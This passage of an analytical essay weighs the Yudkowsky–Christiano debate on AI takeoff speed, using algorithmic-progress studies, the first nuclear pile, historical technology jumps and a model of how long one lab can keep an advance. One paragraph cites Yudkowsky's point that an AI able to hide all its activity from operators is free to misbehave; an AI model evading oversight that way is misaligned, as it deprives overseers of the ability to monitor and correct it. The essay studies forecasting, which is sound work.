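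The correction shows that the match itself did not stun forecasters. But by then they knew about the win over Fan Hui, which DeepMind had announced in January and Yudkowsky had already called the bigger shock. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is better evidence of what people expected earlier. Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took less than two years.

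Bostrom's extrapolation would have been reasonable if effort had kept growing as before, so its failure fits Christiano's account. But AlphaGo doesn't show that a big lab's arrival explains the whole jump, because Facebook was also putting money into Go by late 2015 and its program was much weaker.

### Rare large ideas

Large improvements can still occur while the average improvement shrinks. Suppose researchers test ideas in random order. Whatever the sizes of the ideas, the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the biggest so far. If it is, its margin over the previous record depends on how the sizes are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, that margin will typically be about a tenth of the old record.

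With a heavy tail, by contrast, improvements become rarer as the search continues, but they don't become smaller. Suppose the probability that an idea is larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible size and α sets how quickly ideas become rarer as size increases. If α is 1, a new record has an even chance of being at least twice as big as the old one, whether it comes after a thousand ideas or a million.

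Researchers start with ideas that look promising rather than working in random order, and they probably judge the most unusual ideas least accurately. Years of searching may therefore use up the large improvements that looked large beforehand but leave some that didn't.

In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a distribution with at least some of this shape. He wrote that every frontier company often finds changes that make its compute go about 1.2 times as far, sometimes finds one that doubles it, and once in a while finds one that multiplies it by about 10. Since the gains multiply, one tenfold improvement equals nearly 13 of the 1.2-fold ones. If this is right, companies at the state of the art still find very large improvements. These would not be unshared jumps if every company finds its own, or if they all find the same ones at about the same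 time.

Byrnes doubts Amodei's numbers. He argues that the improvements would multiply to at least 3,000-fold over seven years, far more than he can account for, and he suspects double counting. For example, suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their power that it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, though the only overall change is that it owns more chips. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows vastly more than he does about training these models.

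### Taking progress apart

In 2024, Anson Ho and others compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. An average rate like this doesn't show whether the progress came from thousands of small tweaks or a few big ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had mattered.

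Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT-led team, began with a small, modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and only a handful approached or passed a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the switch to the transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the team measured a combined saving of only 7.9-fold. This overlap is another reason for returns to diminish, since one improvement often leaves less compute for the next to save.

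This left nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether some ideas become more valuable with scale. They trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, they found that error fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at the small end of their experiments and 29-fold at a larger scale. Extending their curves to the largest compute budgets gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017's scale and 352-fold at 2023's.

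Together, the improvements could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the transformer supplied 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction 16%. The remaining 12%, a factor of about 2.6, came from everything else.

The total is very uncertain. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the results at one small scale fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepted that a few ideas which improve with scale may explain much of the gain that his own study had measured. But he objected that the experiments were tiny and that the team had extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. The team may also have underrated the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly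 any time on large LSTMs. The two big ideas still accounted for most of the gain under every assumption the team tried, so that finding is more certain than the total.

A successor study, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), covers years after the transformer arrived. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better recipes cut the compute needed 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year, while better text cut it 12-fold.

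Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data mattered most to algorithmic progress. Much of the work on data consists of filtering web pages more carefully, which sounds like the laborious, incremental progress that Christiano expects from a crowded field. Millidge also saw signs that bigger changes to models and training methods were returning in 2025, so new ideas have not simply become smaller each year.

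Small experiments could miss a lot. Patel and Han point out that much work on model design since 2019 has made huge training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small models benefit little from that work. Careful filtering may help a large model less, because it has room to learn from mediocre text as well.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about design, though he calls himself far from an expert. He credits the core learning method with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, leaving aside the transformer and Chinchilla. As a check, he uses the program nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for running them more efficiently and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, but it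 shows that several smaller improvements can multiply into a huge total.

One critic listed 15 techniques from leading Chinese models that Hans Gundlach's team hadn't tested, and thought that one of them, a training method called Muon, was worth a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach replied that the study covered only 2012 to 2023. That period also excludes reasoning models, which Ho and a co-author estimated were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If that is right, a very large improvement appeared in 2024, when the field was already crowded.

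Byrnes thinks this history favors a view he associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in about three years. But Byrnes takes the view that researchers exhaust an approach quickly as support for a sudden takeoff. If a field uses up a new approach's improvements within a few years, the people who discover the next approach may not need long to get most of what it offers, although jumps within each approach become less likely.

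### The transformer

Yudkowsky offered the transformer as an example of the kind of key insight that Christiano considered rare. Christiano thought its advantage was modest, and said in September 2021 that an LSTM with continuing small fixes would need only about three times as much compute as a transformer. Gundlach's team found a bigger gap even in their smallest comparison, although they tested an LSTM without the later fixes. The evidence since then favors Yudkowsky on the size of this one idea.

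Researchers at Google published the transformer design in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, a year later. DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction too. Rivals got both improvements by reading about them, so we can't learn from either case how long a lab could have kept such an idea to itself.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, the transformer's advantage was already large in 2017 and then grew more than fourfold as labs built bigger models. An idea whose benefit grows with scale gives its discoverer a smaller initial lead, and rivals have years to adopt it before it reaches full value. A small team that finds such an idea may also be unable to use it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a very small scale, methods improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips.

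The same property makes such ideas harder to find. Researchers normally test a change on a small model first and drop it if it does little. An idea that helps only large models will look mediocre in that test, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some might even make small models worse. Starting with cheap experiments would then leave large improvements to be found by the few labs that can afford expensive ones, and those labs might not all run the same experiments.

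*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the dependence on scale. Economists usually write capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the training compute, so better methods help at any scale. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better methods add nothing until the lab gets more compute. Under this formula, a lab whose AI suddenly invented much better methods would have to wait for more chips before it could move far ahead of other labs.

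But another possible explanation in the paper is that the best ideas so far have favored large scale because researchers were scaling up and looked for ideas that would help. If so, the record partly reflects what they were looking for, and methods that would do a great deal with little compute may have had far less attention. A lab that ran short of chips would have good reason to start looking for them.

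## Thresholds that let a small idea have a large effect

A crowd of researchers can try nearly every small change to an AI system, but how much each change does depends on how the system works. Some designs may have a threshold, a point at which a small change has a very large effect on what the system can do. Even in a field as crowded as the one Christiano describes, a lab that crossed a threshold would end up with a vastly better system after making the same kind of modest improvement as its rivals.

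Yudkowsky objected to this argument throughout his September exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought Christiano's essay relied repeatedly on the intuition that a design with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. In his view, a small change in technology can produce a large change in ability. AlphaGo added very little to existing AI methods, if those include everything down to matrix multiplication, but it still broke the trend in Go. He also argued that a small change in ability can have a large effect. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has good reason to behave, but one that can hide all of it is free to misbehave.

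### The nuclear pile

The first nuclear reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The pile's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A pile that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ of them after *n* generations. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by only 0.2%. Starting from a million neutrons, they give:

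| Generations | Neutrons if *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons if *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2,717,000 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 21.9 billion |

After 100 generations the two piles are still fairly similar. After 10,000, one has nearly 500 million times as many neutrons as the other.

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse pile existed before the first one that worked, but he placed it "one hour earlier". So Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first can be true even if nobody has time to profit from that version or prepare for the next. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to behave the same way. Progress runs away if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies out if it leads to less than one.

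But the pile also shows that a sharp threshold can come with plenty of warning. Growth is slow just above it. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 13,800 generations to grow a millionfold, compared with 145 at a factor of 1.1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first pile in December 1942, its factor was about 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled roughly every two minutes. Fermi shut it down at half a watt. The team had counted neutrons as they stacked the layers, so they knew in advance which layer would take the pile over the threshold.

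Takeoff depends on how long a generation of AI improvement lasts compared with the time it takes to raise the factor. If a generation is a round of research lasting several months, a system just past the threshold would need years to pull far ahead, and its builders or their rivals might raise the factor further in the meantime. If a generation lasts a few minutes, nobody else would have time to react.

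### A day or a month

Christiano's reply was about this slow region. In these debates, an AI "fooms" if it improves itself to overwhelming ability in a short time. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if a system could foom in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". He later guessed that the time an AI would need was halving every year. At that rate, it would fall from a month to a day in about five years.

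Yudkowsky accepted that a slower system would come first, but not that it would come much earlier. Ajeya Cotra suggested stating the difference between his view and Christiano's in terms of the time a system needs to improve itself, which is infinite if it can never do so. Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something very long and then keep falling.

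Christiano thought GPT-3 could already improve itself to any level in a finite time, given about five person-years of engineering and computers that never broke, although he thought it might take billions of years. Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-3 could do this even if it had a billion times as long to think as AI systems from 30 years later.

The arithmetic of the pile supports Christiano's view if builders raise the factor gradually, and Yudkowsky's if one new idea can take the factor from well below 1 to well above it, skipping the slow region. We can't use Christiano's estimate of a yearly halving to decide which will happen, because he based it on the current rate of progress in hardware and software, and a threshold would break that trend.

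### Bitcoin and the steam engine

Yudkowsky also asked for an earlier paper that had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and had produced a currency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before, but nobody could name one. There was also no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

The example is weaker than it sounds, because Bitcoin did almost no business at first. It started in January 2009, and its first well-known purchase, two pizzas for 10,000 bitcoins, came in May 2010. A tenth of that business would have been next to nothing. An older digital currency, e-gold, handled around $2 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Yudkowsky would answer that a company ran e-gold and the authorities could prosecute it. He argued that a version of e-gold that was 10% better would be just as illegal, so only an idea big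 enough to get around the law could succeed. This is a real threshold, but Bitcoin still took years to matter after crossing it.

Bitcoin's code was public, and by 2011 other people had launched nearly identical currencies, which did a tiny fraction of its business. Yudkowsky is therefore right that nearly identical technologies can have very different impacts. But people want money that others already accept, and it is less clear that they would refuse to use an AI almost as good as the best one.

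A commenter on one of the transcripts compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push it along at 1 km/h, and once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Another commenter replied that early steam engines lacked several important ideas and still worked, but badly. Thomas Savery's engine of 1698 and Thomas Newcomen's of 1712 pumped water but burned enormous amounts of coal. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769, but no steam locomotive ran on rails until 1804.

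Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, agreed that the first generally intelligent AI would be poor compared with later ones, but he said this didn't show how it would compare with what came before. The first atomic bombs were weak compared with the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s, but a single one could destroy a city.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky gave the most weight to the example of humans. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech", yet they have developed none of the technology that took humans to the Moon. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but the resulting brain could also learn the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant. Since evolution had time to change only a limited number of genes, he concluded that a fairly small change to a design can open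 up many fields at once.

Christiano had already answered this in 2018. He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select for usefulness. A process that selects for one trait tends to improve it continuously, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution selected for surviving offspring, with the ability to do science as a side effect, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. They would want any change that made their systems more general as early as possible, even if they had to give up some speed or money for it, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage on the way to human level should already be doing valuable work.

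Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano gave a reason why AI might go differently from evolution, then treated smooth progress as the default. Whatever evolution was selecting for, Yudkowsky said, its success shows that a design for general intelligence exists and is close to a chimpanzee's. That is good evidence that thresholds are possible, but Christiano's reply still makes it less likely that engineers looking for generality will get all of it in one step.

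In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting all along for the ability to accumulate culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo tested the first claim by asking whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, selection for that ability would have produced the change sooner. But Christiano's conclusion then depends on AI developers not overlooking similarly simple changes.

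Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the change had been. Christiano guessed that it was mainly a bigger brain with more neurons. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky pointed out that an elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as ours, and asked why elephants or large dinosaurs hadn't developed human-level intelligence first if size were enough. Christiano answered that elephants mostly need big brains to run big bodies, and that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans and chimpanzees separated. Yudkowsky thought one would expect this growth if those animals had acquired better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having.

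Yudkowsky and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed about what separates humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky didn't insist on a major new algorithm, and Christiano accepted that some changes in wiring had accompanied the increase in brain size. If most of the difference was size, the example is weaker evidence against the crowded-field argument, because a rival can match a larger AI system by buying more chips.

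Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, described another possibility, that human brains may merely have become good enough for culture to accumulate, and that accumulated culture made spaceships possible. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses a similar account to reject the comparison between human evolution and AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture let humans pass on what they learned. AI developers have never had that problem, since they train their systems on the written record of human culture and can copy whatever a system learns. If Pope is right, AI has no equivalent threshold left to cross.

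### Bensinger and Shah

Bensinger was puzzled that Christiano had called sudden-threshold models "bonkers". He could see how somebody might reach that view from detailed knowledge of how intelligence works, but not from the efficiency of the research field. His reason was that "even a perfectly efficient market isn't omniscient", since investors can't price in a fact of nature that nobody has discovered.

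Bensinger illustrated this with a story in which an alien announces in 1800 that completely new physics will one day let humans build bombs that destroy cities. People might then ask how powerful the first bomb will be, and whether building it will take a nation or only a lone inventor. Bensinger thought a survey of earlier inventions would be almost no help, because the answers depend on the physics. In his view, even a little uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more useful than a long list of inventions like steam engines and telescopes.

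Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, thought the list was worth more than that. He argued that if new facts rarely have an immediate large impact in field after field, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and we should expect the pattern to continue. If one technology in 20 had made a huge jump, he would start with a 5% chance of a huge jump for any new technology and adjust it as he learned the details. "Totally new physics" would be an important detail, but he couldn't find an equivalent for AI. He didn't see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, or why human level should be more special than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

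Bensinger replied that human intelligence had already taken over the world once, so somebody building "a new human" shouldn't start from the average impact of inventions, just as somebody walking into a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Shah instead imagined a woman named Alice. If he knew only that she had a home in the United States, he would give less than a 10% chance that she kept a fake skeleton in it. Learning that she ran a haunted house every Halloween would change his mind, but until then he would judge by other people's homes.

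Probability theory allows for both. If the starting probability that a technology will jump is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. If a technology that jumps is ten times as likely to have some feature as one that doesn't, then finding the feature raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Bensinger thought general intelligence was such a feature, but Shah did not. Shah said the real question was whether general intelligence is something like new physics or a larger version of ordinary AI.

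The evidence since 2021 has mostly favored Shah. Large language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in 2026. They were the same kind of system as GPT-3, with more compute and better training, and each generation was useful before the next arrived. There could still be a threshold further on. Shah said only that he saw no detail that should move him far from his starting point, and that such a detail might turn up.

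Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that if ignorance of the facts justified a probability above 5% for AI, as Bensinger argued, it would also justify one for every start-up that says it is about to transform an industry. The success of these start-ups also depends on facts of nature that an outsider can't check. Peter Thiel, who believes in secrets and has been an outstanding investor, had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to fulfilling them.

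### How often technologies jump

Shah had chosen 5% for the sake of argument. A commenter on the transcript had read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, ranging from candle making to spaceflight, and judged whether progress in each had ever jumped. Nineteen had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the cases looked big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Wikipedia's editors presumably hadn't chosen the technologies for being sudden, so the list was a fair source for a base rate. But the judgments were quick, and the commenter suspected that an interest in sudden jumps had led to some false positives.

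Shah thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology would have a big jump at some point in its history. The jump that Yudkowsky feared would have to come when AI was near human level, be far larger than most of the 12, and happen in a field where people had been using up the easy improvements for 60 years. Shah said these conditions would lower his estimate to well below 5% if he ignored the chance that his whole approach was mistaken. Timing also matters a lot in the commenter's estimates. They gave a typical technology about a 10% chance of ever having a large and clear jump, and gave those that have one about a 1% chance of having it in any given year, which makes 0.1% a year overall. For AI, they raised these to 30% and 2%, which makes 0.6% a year.

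Several of the 12 cases were also doubtful. The commenter had listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. Shah replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and that their size advantage took decades to develop. Someone else pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. The commenter still counted it because it was so much better for making circuits small. Whether the transistor counts as a big jump depends on whether one measures the design's potential or what people could do with it at the time.

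Shah objected to counting petroleum as a jump for a similar reason. Its use rose abruptly, but nobody had been trying to maximise petroleum use, and he wanted to know whether heating a home had suddenly become easier. He agreed that nuclear weapons were a true jump. He also accepted the printing press, noting that few people had been working on better ways to copy books, and was inclined to accept rockets and aluminium.

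AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

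The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend, in 20 of the trends. They traced these jumps to 63 events, only ten of which produced large, robust jumps. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Nuclear weapons were among the most extreme cases, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of trend, which would barely meet the researchers' ten-year minimum.

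AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Its 32% is therefore not directly comparable with the commenter's 24%. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that technology never jumps.

Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and contained only two jumps, neither of them large. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on measures people care about, although six trends are too few to show much.

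### A jump that several teams can make

A technology can improve suddenly even when several teams are competing to develop it. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), is an example. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, they went around four times as fast as the best passenger liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. But a newspaper had offered a large prize, and several other teams were preparing to fly. If Alcock and Brown had crashed, another team would probably have made much the same jump soon afterwards.

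Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A rocket that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any bomber. Grace notes that anyone following rocket progress could have predicted the jump in speed. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957. The United States was already testing its own, the Atlas, and flew one over its full range in November 1958.

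In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the highest temperature that theory was thought to allow. The next year a related material did so at over 90 degrees, 140 years ahead of the trend. The first result was public, so other laboratories knew which materials to search, and by 1988 the record was about 125 degrees.

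The atomic bomb is the best example of a jump that rivals couldn't match for years. The United States had one in 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested its own in 1949. Scientists had published the discovery of fission in 1939, and several countries had started work on a bomb during the war, but the others lacked an effort the size of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Although physics determined how powerful the first bomb would be, the length of the American lead depended on how much work its rivals still had to do.

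## The arithmetic of several labs searching at once

How long a lab keeps an advance to itself depends on how soon any rival makes the same advance. A simple model shows how the number of rivals affects that time. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates of how fast real labs work.

Suppose *n* labs are searching for the same advance and learn nothing from each other. In any given week, each lab still looking has the same chance of finding it, however long it has already looked. If each lab's discovery rate is *r* per year, a lab takes 1/*r* years on average to find the advance, and the chance that it is still looking after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The labs together search *n* times as fast, so the first discovery takes 1/(*nr*) years on average. The remaining *n* − 1 labs take a further 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) years on average to make the second discovery, and this gap is the first lab's lead.

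If five labs would each need two years on average to make a discovery alone, *r* is 0.5 per year, and the first discovery takes about 5 months on average. The other four labs have a combined rate of 2 per year, so the first lab's lead averages 6 months. The chance that it lasts more than a year is e^(−2), or about 14%.

A year's lead is therefore unlikely for any one advance, but AI developers make many advances. Over ten of them, the chance that every lead is shorter than a year is only 23%, which leaves a 77% chance of at least one longer lead. The longest of the ten averages nearly 18 months. The results depend heavily on the number of labs:

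| Labs | Average wait for first discovery | Average lead | Chance that a lead exceeds a year | Chance of at least one such lead in ten advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 61% | over 99% |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 14% | 77% |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.1% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.2 months | 1.3 months | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

So crowding shortens the typical lead but doesn't rule out a long one, and with only five labs, at least one long lead is close to certain over enough advances. Most long leads would be on minor improvements. An unshared jump requires a long lead on a large improvement. If one advance in ten is large, the chance of at least one such lead is about 13% over ten advances and nearly half over fifty.

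The table also exaggerates the benefit of having many labs, because in it each new lab adds to the total effort. If the total stayed at 2.5 discoveries per year however many labs shared it, the average lead would be 9.6 months with two labs, 6 months with five and 4.9 months with fifty. The lead depends on the combined search speed of the discoverer's rivals. Five giant labs would therefore keep it nearly as short as fifty medium-sized ones, provided that a lab ten times the size searches ten times as fast, which it won't if its researchers all follow the same hunches.

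The model assumes that a lab gets no closer to the advance by searching, which fits a lucky insight better than a long engineering project. Christiano expects useful things to take a lot of work, so suppose instead that the advance has four steps, each taking a lab six months on average. One lab alone still needs two years. With five labs, the first now finishes after about a year, because no lab can finish through a single lucky insight. But the average lead falls only from 6 months to 5.4, and the chance of a lead longer than a year from 14% to 9%. Requiring more steps doesn't shorten leads much by itself. It helps rivals mainly if they can see what the leader is doing while work remains, which is why Christiano stressed that others may notice.

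### Unequal labs and copying

For a given total rate of search, the average lead is shortest when all the labs are equally good. Suppose one lab makes such discoveries at 2 per year and each of four rivals at 0.1. The total is 2.4 per year, almost the same as before, so someone following only the best available system would hardly notice the difference. But the strong lab now comes first five times out of six. When it does, its lead averages 2.5 years, because the other four labs together make only 0.4 discoveries per year. About two thirds of these leads last more than a year.

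Both fields have five labs and produce advances at about the same pace, but only one is crowded in the way Christiano's argument requires.

Copying can undo the difference. Rivals may learn from papers, from people they hire or from the leader's product, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. If the first discovery by one of the five equal labs adds 1.5 per year to the rate at which each rival catches up, each rival's rate becomes 2 and the four together have a rate of 8. The average lead then falls from 6 months to 1.5, and the chance of a lead longer than a year drops to about 1 in 3,000. The same amount of copying would cut the strong lab's average lead from 2.5 years to less than two months, although its rivals would be no better at making discoveries themselves.

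Secrecy therefore helps some leaders much more than others. If the discoverer among the five equal labs can prevent all copying for six months, its average lead rises from 1.5 months to 4.3. Even perfect secrecy would raise it to only 6 months, because its rivals are still searching. The same secrecy would give the strong lab with weak rivals the full 2.5 years.

### What the labs have in common

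In the model, each lab succeeds or fails independently. But real labs use similar chips, hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so whatever makes an idea easier for one tends to make it easier for the others.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that shared circumstances explained why scientists often make the same discovery separately. He called a discovery a multiple if two or more parties made it independently, and a singleton if only one did. In *Creativity in Science* (2004), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton quotes Merton's claim that discoveries "become virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

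Cheaper compute could cause discoveries to cluster. Suppose an idea is useless for a decade, until chips fall to a certain price, after which each of five labs finds it at a rate of 4 per year. On average, the first lab then finds it in about three weeks, the second follows about three weeks later, and all five have it after about seven months. A historian would see a cluster, but the lead is short because the idea has become easy to find, not because the labs all started on the same day. If each lab still found it at only 0.5 per year once chips were cheap, the average lead would be 6 months, as before, and the discoveries would look close together only in comparison with the decade in which nobody found the idea.

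An enabling condition can also reach some labs before others. If every lab's compute doubles each year, a lab with twice as much as its rivals can reach the scale needed to try an idea a year before they can. This matters for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage seems to grow with model size.

Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied whether shared information leads to parallel inventions among engineers who develop standards for mobile phone networks. These engineers were convenient to study because their standards organization publishes its documents and meeting attendance lists, and their employers patent almost everything they invent. The data covered 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms. Kang and Bekkers compared pairs of patents, using software to identify similar inventions and patent examiners' decisions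 to identify identical ones. Parallel inventions were more common when both firms had received the same information from a meeting, and more common still when the inventors had attended in person. Attendance made similar inventions up to about five times as likely, but the probability for any one pair was still only 2 or 3%.

Some of this effect may come from firms sending people to meetings on problems they were already working on. Even so, the effect is a reason to doubt that rival searches are independent. Labs whose researchers talk to each other should match one another's advances sooner than the simple model predicts, and they are also more likely to neglect the same things.

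If every lab dismisses an idea, each one's rate of finding it is zero, and fifty labs will find it no sooner than five would. An outsider who finds it keeps a lead until the labs copy it. Steven Byrnes expects this to happen with brain-like learning algorithms.

Even a partial blind spot can matter. Suppose half of all ideas sound promising and half don't, and each of five equal labs finds a given promising idea at a rate of 0.95 per year and a given unpromising one at 0.05. The average rate is still 0.5, as in the original example. But the lead averages about 3 months on a promising idea and 5 years on an unpromising one, and across all ideas 42% of leads exceed a year, compared with 14% before. An average over a whole field can therefore be a poor guide to the lead on its strangest idea, the one Yudkowsky worries about.

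### Counting the discoverers

How fast a lab finds things is hard to measure, but historians can count how many people made a given discovery. In 1963 the historian of science Derek Price suggested a simple model for such counts, in which a thousand blindfolded men each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several and many get none.

If ideas have an average of μ discoverers each, and all the discoveries are independent, then the share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is close to e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer per idea:

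- 37% of ideas have no discoverer.
- 37% have exactly one.
- 26% have more than one.

Historians can list only the 63% of ideas that somebody found, and about 42% of those are multiples. The proportion is higher among discoverers because each multiple has at least two of them, so 63% of all discoverers share their discovery with somebody else. A researcher could reasonably conclude that somebody always finds the available ideas, even though more than a third go unfound.

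The number of multiples also depends on how fast news travels, because people usually stop looking for something once they hear that somebody has found it. In the example with five equal labs, 86% of discoveries would be multiples if the news took a year to reach the other labs, but only 15% if it took a month, even though the labs would be equally good at searching in both cases. A low number of multiples in a field that publishes quickly is therefore weak evidence that the runners-up were far behind.

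Simonton tested Price's model on historical lists of multiples. According to Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, a 1978 study found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by the earlier sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. In 1986, Simonton added a third list and estimated that the probability that nobody finds a given idea is over one third. That implies an average of less than about 1.1 discoverers per idea, so the example's average of one is realistic under this model.

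The estimate of the average relies on the proportions within a list of multiples, because the list leaves out ideas that only one person, or nobody, discovered. Under the Poisson formula, the number of three-way discoveries divided by the number of two-way ones is μ/3, where μ is the average. A list with one three-way discovery for every three two-way ones therefore gives an average of one. Simonton suspected that the lists left out many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, two-way discoveries are underrepresented, the true average is lower than the estimate, and the share of ideas that nobody found is higher.

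A good fit doesn't show what produced the multiples, either. Simonton took the fit as evidence that chance plays a large part in discovery, and a 1979 study of 579 multiples found more support for chance than for Merton's kind of explanation. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner answered with a different model, in which news of one discovery changes the chance of another. Simonton replied that this effect was so small in the data that the two models made almost the same predictions, and that it ran opposite to the direction their theory required. That weakens their theory, but it also means the shape of the distribution can hardly distinguish the two models.

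Simonton ran computer simulations of six models built on the same random process. In some the supply of ideas ran out, in some scientists heard about each other's successes and failures, and in some the ideas differed in difficulty. All six produced the same distribution of two-way, three-way and larger multiples, but they differed in how many ideas nobody found. A list of multiples therefore can't show how often everyone misses the same idea.

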